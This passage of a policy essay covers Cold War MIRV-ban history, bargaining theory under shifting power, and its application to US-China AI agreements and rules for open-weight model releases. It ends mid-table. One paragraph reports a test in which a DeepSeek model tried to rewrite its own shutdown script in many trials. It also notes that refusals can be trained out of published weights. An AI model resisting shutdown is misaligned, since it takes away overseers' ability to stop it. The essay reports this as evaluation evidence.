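In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had given more thought to "the implications of a MIRVed world" when the decisions were being made in 1969 and 1970. Krepon replies in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that Kissinger and every other key participant knew MIRVs would lead to many more warheads, greater danger to land-based missiles and a faster arms race. The records support Krepon. Kissinger's staff sent him the 3,200-warhead forecast in June 1969, and in July 1970 he wrote to Nixon about the threat Soviet MIRVs would pose to American missiles. More study would probably not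 have changed the decision, because the White House already had the main facts.

Kissinger gave a fuller defence in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time in 1983. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme the United States could use to counter the Soviet build-up, and that he and his colleagues had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. He also wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban, which is hard to believe, since Nixon had stopped his own negotiators from raising the subject.

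Kissinger's claim about accuracy was better supported. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that Soviet engineers struggled to make their early MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos, although the United States did not know this at the time. American intelligence estimates instead attributed to Moscow a plan to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war", as Podvig (2008) recounts in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. Soviet MIRVs probably threatened American missiles less at first than officials in Washington feared, but the fear still made later agreements harder to reach.

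### Would Moscow have agreed?

A test ban would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind in a technology the United States had already tested. But Garthoff told GBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted one. They understood that the United States would keep what it had learned from its tests, but thought a ban would be worth it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Kissinger in particular knew Moscow could not accept inspections. He also recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had.

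These are recollections from many years later, and Garthoff became more cautious. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, recorded after the Soviet Union collapsed, he said that Moscow had not yet decided the question in 1970. He concluded that "we'll never know" because the United States never made its best offer.

Soviet weapons policy gives more reason for doubt. Arbatov and Dvorkin (2016), in the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, report that the Soviet government approved developing a heavy missile with MIRVs in 1969, the year the talks opened. Soviet political leaders relied on the armed forces and the defence industry to choose weapons, and nobody at the top discussed whether such missiles might make war more likely. Two design bureaus competed to build a lighter missile with MIRVs, and the leadership deployed both designs although it had planned to choose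 one.

Krepon thinks hard-liners in both capitals wanted to avoid a ban. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the first SALT talks and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on ABMs, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

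The two countries also had different deadlines for verifying a ban. Because the Soviet Union was behind, the United States could have verified Soviet compliance until the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1972 or 1973. The Soviet Union could no longer verify American compliance after the summer of 1970, when American testing ended. The American lead also made a ban harder for the Soviet Union to accept, because if the ban had later collapsed, the United States could have deployed MIRVs at once, while the Soviet Union would still have had years of testing to do.

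Garthoff thought a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) was "barely possible" when SALT began, very difficult by 1970 and virtually impossible afterwards. Kieninger thinks there may have been one last chance in July 1971, when the chief Soviet negotiator asked about a complete ban on anti-ballistic missiles, which might have led to a MIRV ban. On either view, the best time was before the talks had properly started.

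New Soviet documents could help if they showed what the military told political leaders about a test ban in 1969 and 1970. But if the leaders never considered the question, the archives may not contain an answer. The safer conclusion is that the United States lost the chance to find out whether Moscow would agree. To keep that chance, it needed only to pause its tests for a few months and make a serious offer.

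### What Washington would have given up

A permanent ban would have required the United States to give up much more than a pause would have. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and many members of Congress opposed new military spending. MIRVs were a relatively cheap response because they multiplied the warheads on missiles the United States already had.

They also suited American forces better than Soviet ones. In 1980, by American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, which were vulnerable to accurate MIRVs. The United States had only 24 percent of its warheads on land-based missiles and half on submarines, which are much harder to find.

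Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that American governments wanted a technological lead partly to reassure their allies. West Germany, for example, might have wanted its own nuclear weapons if it had stopped believing that the United States would defend it. New weapons also helped Nixon win conservative support for arms control. Cameron considers the 1972 agreement the best deal available, given the Soviet build-up and congressional resistance to new American programmes.

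On this account, Nixon and Kissinger preferred MIRVs to a ban, and delay helped them get their way. The case is therefore not an example of leaders losing an option they wanted by deliberating for too long. They had already received several warnings about the deadline, so another would not have changed their minds. A better estimate of how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up might have. By 1979 Kissinger was telling the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

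### How final was the deadline?

Potter, writing in 1977, called it a "myth" that the time for a verifiable ban had passed. Negotiators had already found a way to count MIRVs without inspectors. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them. This worked less well where old and new missiles fitted the same launchers. For example, the United States needed only minor changes to convert silos for its single-warhead Minuteman II to hold the MIRVed Minuteman III.

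Potter suggested a ban on routine test flights of missiles already in service. These flights were as visible as the original tests. The US Air Force had launched an average of 43 land-based missiles a year since 1961 and told the Senate that it would lose confidence in them if it could launch only five to ten. Potter hoped that commanders who could no longer test missiles with MIRVs would replace them with single-warhead missiles that they could test. The ban would cover only land-based missiles, because MIRVs on submarines were less vulnerable and might even make deterrence more stable.

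The proposal shows that some option to act remained, but it had become slower, less certain and far more difficult. In 1969 a ban would have stopped a weapon that neither country had deployed, whereas by 1977 both countries would have had to give up missiles they had spent years building, against the resistance of the services that operated them. Nobody could say how soon commanders would lose confidence in their missiles, and a government that mainly wanted to threaten cities could have kept its old ones anyway, since hitting a city does not require much accuracy.

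In January 1993 the United States and Russia agreed in the START II treaty to ban land-based missiles with MIRVs, but the treaty never took effect. When Arbatov and Dvorkin wrote in 2016, such missiles still carried most of Russia's strategic warheads.

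## Whether agreements get harder as power becomes more unequal

In 1946 the United States alone had atomic bombs, and in 1969 it alone was testing MIRVs. Both times its lead made a deal harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Some people who want early agreements on AI conclude from such cases that states should bargain while they are roughly equal, because a state that has pulled far ahead will have little reason to share power, and the others will have little reason to believe its promises. Two arguments support this view, and they imply different deadlines. The first is that a stronger state could break its promises, and the second is that some bargains appeal to both sides only while nobody knows who will win.

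### Promises that a stronger state could break

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how two well-informed states can go to war even though both would prefer a settlement. One cause is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to refrain from using its strength later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by Robert Powell as the standard account of how a shift in power can cause this problem.

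Suppose two states, A and B, both want control of something worth 1 now and 3 later. Fighting reduces each state's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps control for good. A has a 50 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 to A.

B can offer A full control for the present, which is worth 1. Later, B will concede only what A could then gain by fighting. If A's chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent by then, that is 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2. B can therefore credibly promise at most 1.2 in total, and A does better by fighting now. If A's chance will fall only to 40 percent, A can expect 1.1 later and 2.1 in total, so the bargain can hold. The bargain fails if A's chance will fall below about one in three.

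An even split, worth 2 to each state, would leave both better off than a war. A rejects it only because B would have no reason to honour it later. If fighting lowered A's payoff by more than 1, instead of 0.1, A would prefer peace however weak it expected to become. This is one reason to think nuclear-armed states will tolerate large shifts in power.

The commitment problem is worst before the shift, while the weakening state, A, still has a good chance of winning a war. Afterwards A will settle for 0.2 because it can't expect to do better. On this argument, agreement is still possible as power becomes more unequal, but the period beforehand is dangerous and the eventual agreement is poor for the weaker side.

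### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a different kind of bargain, in which the United States and China could agree now that whichever of them first develops superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would probably rather have a guaranteed 20 percent of future power than a 20 percent chance of all of it.

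One way to express this preference is to value each share at its square root. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2. The favourite also gains, since a guaranteed 80 percent is worth 0.89 and an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.8. But once the favourite has won, it has everything, which is worth 1, and it no longer wants to keep the agreement because doing so would reduce that to 0.89.

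Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works out how the gains from such a deal change with the odds. In its example, the winner of a race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each government values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the race. Giving both governments that amount leaves 9,800 units, or 98 percent of the total, as the gain from a deal.

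The table gives this gain at other odds. The last column repeats the calculation for governments that are less afraid of losing, using the square-root values above and assuming the loser gets nothing.

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Gain from a deal | Gain with square-root values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 84% | 32% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% | 18% |
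| 95% | 63% | 37% | 10% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% | 2% |

Waiting tends to reduce the gain, and Forethought proves that this holds on average whatever the odds are today. If the odds are even now and one side will be a 90 percent favourite next year, the gain falls from 98 to 60 percent, whichever side that turns out to be. The weaker state has more reason to sign early and the leader has more reason to hold out, although the weaker state could offer the leader a larger share for signing now.

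However, the figures give less reason to hurry than the general argument does. If the leader's chance of winning were 80 percent, the first group of governments would still gain 84 percent of the total, and an even split would suit both sides until that chance passed about 92 percent. If governments instead valued power by the square root of their share, the leader would reject an even split once its chance passed 71 percent. A government that valued power in proportion to its share would gain nothing from a deal at any odds. The deadline for a deal therefore depends on how much the leaders in Washington and Beijing fear losing compared with how much they want to win, which nobody has measured.

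### Why an early deal might not last

A deal made before the race still has to hold once the race is decided, which brings back the commitment problem. Forethought accepts that a state confident of taking nearly everything would have a strong reason to break its word, and that lost reputation or sanctions would not deter it. The paper suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace, so that no single breach would be decisive, or hand enforcement to AI systems that would uphold the terms even against the state that built them. Nobody has tried such systems. A state might also secretly develop the technology it needed to break away. Forethought is tentatively "more hopeful than not" that a deal could be enforced.

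Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do to reassure its rivals before gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt most ordinary signals would work. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Spending money to show good intentions proves little, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason to spend it. Intentions can also change as new leaders take office or existing ones get used to having more power.

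A stronger measure would keep many American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

They are more optimistic about a world in which rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would abuse it. The earlier example supports this view, because if A thinks its chance of winning may stay at 50 percent, peace is worthwhile as long as the probability of a fall to 10 percent is below about 42 percent. Uncertainty therefore helps with both problems. But governments that think dominance is unlikely may also see little need for an agreement about it.

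Signing early also means deciding with less knowledge. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government could likewise sign away something before it understands its value.

An expiry date would limit that risk, but the stronger side could then dictate the new terms, and both sides might race to be ahead by then. A right to withdraw is another safeguard. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, because the fastest-built leading data centre took that long to construct. The draft treaty of 2025 would require 12 months. A shorter notice period leaves each state freer to build AI but gives the others less time to respond.

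### Unequal states that signed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the clearest evidence that states can agree despite great inequality. It allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, while every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, the others got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. About 190 countries have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Members accepted inspections that, according to Finke, gave an international body an unprecedented degree of control.

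Most of the weaker states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no bomb to give up. Each lost something by promising not to build one, but gained from its neighbours' promises. The nuclear powers gave up very little. The treaty is therefore good evidence that states will sign an agreement that preserves an inequality, but weak evidence that a leading state will sign one that reduces its lead. In a similar AI agreement, the United States and China would jointly keep dangerous models from everyone else. This would require little trust between them, but would not make them any safer from each other.

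*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written before the May 2026 Beijing summit, argues that if nuclear history is a guide, the United States and China cannot have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. The first SALT agreements partly support this. The two superpowers capped missile launchers once the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, but could not agree to limit missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), where the United States was ahead.

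The same essay also says the United States has only a short time to shape norms before China catches up. These claims are compatible if the early norms are modest. The essay suggests that when a new model clearly exceeds the state of the art in dangerous abilities, its developer should give defenders time to fix their systems, and that China should promise to do the same if it takes the lead. This is a small version of bargaining before the winner is known, since the rule would bind whichever country was ahead.

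A leader may also be able to make concessions that an equal could not. China Books Review proposes that Anthropic's engineers use Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws, to test selected Chinese firms' software. This would make China safer without giving it the model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country with a large lead could slow down during the most dangerous period, and that its rivals might accept the lead if they trusted that country to share the benefits.

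But a state that can safely make a concession may still have no reason to make one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants limits because it is behind and because it intends to cheat. They want the United States to restrict its rivals' access to the technology and move as fast as possible. Forethought's model predicts this reluctance from a leader. If they are right that China wants limits because it is behind, then China is more willing to negotiate now than it would be as an equal, contrary to the view that parity has to come first. The risk of cheating is a separate problem, which two equal states would also have to solve.

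### Early bans that held

Supporters of early agreements often point to bans that states adopted before anyone had deployed the weapon. Three of these bans have lasted for decades, but a fourth, which people cite less often, did not.

| Ban | What states gave up | Military value at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there | Very low | Held, and members later banned mining too |
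| Outer space, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Low, because missiles on the ground did the job better | Held, with some strain |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Modest, because armies had other ways to disable soldiers | Held, though armies still use lasers against sensors |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from the air, for five years | Low, because balloons could not aim | Lapsed, and bombing became routine in the First World War |

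The balloon ban suggests that agreeing early is not enough to make a ban last. By the time governments met to renew it in 1907, aeroplanes and powered airships had appeared, and Germany and France were among the powers that declined to sign. The time limit had let states agree to the ban before they knew what flight would be worth, and then drop it once they knew. The Antarctic Treaty allowed a review after 30 years for a similar reason. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, because members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Antarctica never became important to any country's defence, so the review did not lead members to abandon the treaty.

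The 1967 ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit has been under most strain where breaking it would be useful. From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could send a warhead around the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The United States did not regard this as a violation. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit and use against satellites, which matter far more to armies now than they did in 1967. Russia denied the accusation.

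The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the best case for acting early. The United States was developing laser weapons at the time and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale, so armies might soon have bought them. If armies had spent another ten years buying and training with these lasers, more officers and manufacturers would have had reasons to defend them. An early ban can therefore keep the stakes from rising. But this ban probably lasted because the lasers were never going to decide a war.

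Governments and companies already value leading AI models and have invested enormous sums in them, so a limit on training them would be much more like the 1907 balloon ban than the Antarctic Treaty. The bans that held are a more encouraging precedent for limits on narrow uses of AI that neither side badly wants, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.

### The United States and China in 2026

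The American lead over China is small in models and large in chips. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that about seven times as much AI computing power has gone to the United States as to China since 2022.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months, which is too close to Finke's figure to show a trend. The gap in ability could also grow even if the gap in months stays the same. If AI progress is now twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates for Anthropic, seven months covers as much progress as fourteen months did then. Patell and Guest note that a small early lead might grow as AI helps build better AI. Tighter export controls would widen the gap in chips, while smuggling and Chinese chipmaking would narrow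 it.

Agreements could also get harder because power spreads. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that a rule on AI would hold now because only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries matter, and most have close ties to their governments. It argues that this window will close as companies build international businesses and publish more powerful open-weight models. If that is right, governments should hurry because power is spreading among developers, even if the gap between states is growing.

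Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They barely discussed AI in Beijing in May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. They set up a trade board, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says it appears to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that month that the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this would be a bargain in which the leading powers restrict others.

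The September summit in Washington went a little further. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The two governments also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to cover both the risks and the benefits of AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

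In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding will work, Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

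These talks show that unequal states can agree on AI when the agreement requires little of them. The two presidents have announced no limits on the chips either country may own or the models it may train. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. A country protecting its lead would do this, but so would one that thought the race was close and wanted to win. The talks are therefore poor evidence about whether a wider gap in power would make a more demanding agreement harder to reach.

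### How to find out

If the American lead stays at about seven months and does not compound, neither country may become an overwhelming favourite for years, and the chance to bargain while the winner is uncertain would shrink slowly. If AI research becomes largely automatic and the lead starts to grow, that chance could disappear within a year or two. Researchers could tell which case holds by giving the best American and Chinese models the same tests every few months and recording how many months apart they are and how much their abilities differ.

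However, governments bargain on their beliefs, which may differ from the measurements. If the true odds were even and Chinese officials knew it, but American officials privately put their own chance of dominance at 95 percent, the Americans would demand far more from a deal than the odds justified. Researchers who meet informally with officials and advisers from both countries could ask for their estimates of the odds. They could also ask how large a guaranteed share each side would accept in place of the race, which would show whether either column of the table above is realistic.

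The historical evidence would be stronger if researchers collected failed proposals as well as famous treaties. For each one, they could record how unequal the parties were, how useful the weapon seemed at the time, and how close it was to deployment. If early bans on useful weapons failed as often as late ones, supporters of early action could no longer cite the Antarctic Treaty as evidence. The case for reaching agreements before the power gap widens would also be much weaker if unequal states signed agreements requiring sacrifices about as often as equal ones.

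The most direct test is an offer that requires both sides to give something up. The United States could propose that any developer whose model has dangerous new abilities must give defenders time before releasing it, and offer to follow the rule first. If China accepted, that would show that the present inequality does not prevent an agreement of that size. If China refused now but accepted a similar offer after catching up, that would support the view that the two countries need to be equal in power before they can agree. Washington would give up little by making the offer, because the American company with the strongest such model has already limited access to it while others fixed their software.

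## Setting rules for open-weight releases before models become dangerous

The developer of an open-weight model can give defenders time to prepare only before it publishes the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, control who has access, or withdraw the model.

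A website that hosts the weights can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to casual misuse. But people who have already downloaded the weights can keep and share them, and the developer can't make them install a fix. They can also build new models from the weights, and by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 from Alibaba's Qwen series, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026).

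Safeguards also weaken once a model's weights are published. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can usually train the refusals away. Filters that run on the developer's servers are not included in the download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that when the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them.

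### One release and the rule for the next

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can keep its next model on its servers, and a government can regulate future releases after permitting earlier ones. Because a bad norm can be reversed, it does permanent damage only through the models that developers release under it. If none of those models is dangerous, governments lose little by waiting to set rules.

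A single open-weight release can end everyone's option to keep a dangerous level of ability from spreading. Once a model with that ability is freely available, other developers achieve little by withholding models that are no more capable. The least cautious developer able to reach that level therefore decides when the option ends.

The norm also gets harder to change as people come to rely on it, which is the political half of the Collingridge dilemma. A government could still change the rule, but more people would object. When China proposed new export controls in October 2026, start-ups and research institutions abroad worried about losing the cheap models they had built on, according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

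### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models have usually reached new abilities first, so when one crosses a capability threshold, there is some warning that open models will follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. More recent estimates are shorter. *Open-weight models* collects several from Epoch AI, and AISI has compared models on computer security tasks since 2025.

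| Measured by | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Published October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

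The latest figure, for cyber abilities, is six to seven months. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the lag has started to grow again. The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be training, deliberately or not, on questions that resemble the public tests. If so, the warning time is longer than the public results suggest.

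Many people also can't run a published model right away. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. People with a single consumer chip have to wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI found that these took a year or less to match the best models of the day. This delay gives defenders a second period of warning, but governments can no longer withhold the original model once it has been published.

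### Could anyone make a rule in that time?

AISI measured some of its largest jumps in models' cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models take six to seven months to match them, they will do so around October or November 2026. AISI cautions that the lag it measured can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, but if they do so on that schedule, a government would have little time to set rules.

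A legislature that started in April would probably have missed the deadline. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication. Officials who already have the necessary powers can move faster, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese officials were discussing limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July. Chinese officials proposed export controls in October, but even that took about half the warning period, and the controls still had to be adopted.

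A company can change its own policy at any time, but it may be slow to do so. DeepSeek published its first conditions for releasing dangerous models nearly two years after its R1 model made it famous. An existing rule can therefore take effect when a closed model crosses a threshold, but by then it is too late to start writing one.

The warning also depends on the closed developer testing for the ability and disclosing the result. If an open developer reached the ability first, there would be no warning, and this could happen in one field even while open models trailed in general. Closed developers can lengthen the warning slightly by making their models harder to copy through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and added technical defences.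 If the lag grows after such measures, that will be some evidence that open models were catching up partly by copying.

### From monitoring to testing

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

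Six months later DeepSeek released R1, which put a capable reasoning model beyond the control of any American company. In 2025 a new administration revoked the executive order that had requested the advice, and in July its AI Action Plan supported open-weight models. But the monitoring continued, and the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests leading Chinese models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and that its cyber abilities were similar to those of a closed model released that February.

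The testing of Kimi K3 shows what monitoring can do before a release. Moonshot opened the model to customers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. In between, the British and American institutes tested it together and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked it to develop attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

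Eleven days were therefore enough for a preliminary test, and the result gave no strong reason to delay the release. But the institutes had no power over Moonshot, and their assessment did not specify a score that would have justified withholding the weights. The government had followed the first two parts of the 2024 advice but had not prepared to follow the third.

### Testing the worst version and filtering the data

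OpenAI tried a more demanding test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Assuming that someone would misuse the weights, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and computer attacks, then measured what it could do. This version still performed below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish.

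This is a better test than asking the ordinary version dangerous questions, because people will remove the safeguards once the weights are published. But the test only measures what the model can do at the time, and the release is permanent. Someone may later find a better way to train the same weights or give the model more computing time per task. A developer should therefore want the misused version to fall well below the threshold.

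Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The researchers used a list of terms to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a classifier to choose which of them to remove. This filtering used less than 1 percent of the total training computation. They then attacked the models by training them on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or word fragments. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

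The method has a serious limit, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to a model like Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters and might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems less promising for cyber risks, because attackers need largely the same skills as good programmers.

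A developer also has to decide whether to filter before training starts, well before it has to decide about release. If it waits to see whether the finished model is dangerous, it would have to train again from the beginning. Because filtering costs so little, it is one of the few early measures that are easy to justify even if the danger is unlikely.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. Under the policy, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model with an ordinary overall score may still lead in one of these areas.

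| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, mitigation, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Written evidence of a sufficient margin below the company's "red lines", and committee approval |

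For any model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will also run tests without the filters that protect its online service (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). The committee needs at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams. It may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit the company to publishing its full safety analyses. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether DeepSeek has followed its own rule.

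DeepSeek would give up little by adopting the policy now. As long as open models trail closed ones by several months, few of its models should reach L3, so it can set the rule while no particular product depends on the decision.

The tiers are also flawed because they compare models with one another. If a competitor publishes a model above DeepSeek's red lines, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that is also above those lines would fall into L1 and need only the ordinary assessment. A series of releases can also reach any level of danger through small steps. If each of ten releases is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the tenth model is about 2.4 times as capable as the first. A fixed limit that applied in every tier would prevent this drift.

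Other Chinese companies are moving in a similar direction. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. But Chinese companies had been opening up until recently. Lv (2026) reports in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* that DeepSeek and Alibaba both published the weights of flagship models on August 13.

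### Washington and Beijing regulate different things

Under a voluntary US framework, the government gets up to 30 days of access to certain closed models before release to review them for cyber risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework has so far not covered open models. If that is right, the government gets an early look at models that a developer could later withdraw, but not at open models, which nobody could recall. Including open models would be a simple improvement, although the framework would still not reach Chinese developers.

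China's proposed export controls cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but developers would need approval to transfer the underlying technology. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed a registration process for open releases and overseas licensing. Treating online access and technology transfer differently is roughly right, because a provider can end online access but cannot recall released weights.

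It is less clear that Beijing would use it to stop a dangerous release. The talks in July were largely about keeping advanced technology under Chinese control. The Jamestown Foundation points out that open weights also serve China's security, because its government and armed forces can run the models offline without relying on a foreign provider. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

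### Is the added risk small?

Opponents of early restriction argue that governments should look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get the same help from an existing open model, a stolen copy or a search engine, withholding one more model mainly hurts honest users.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows that the answer differs between groups. Suppose a group that can't download a model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the ability is worth q to the group, publishing the model raises the group's expected ability at that date by

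q × e^(−λt).

The table gives this gain as a share of q, using Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. Opportunistic attackers are people with few resources who would use a free model but not look for a substitute.

| Group | Average wait | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
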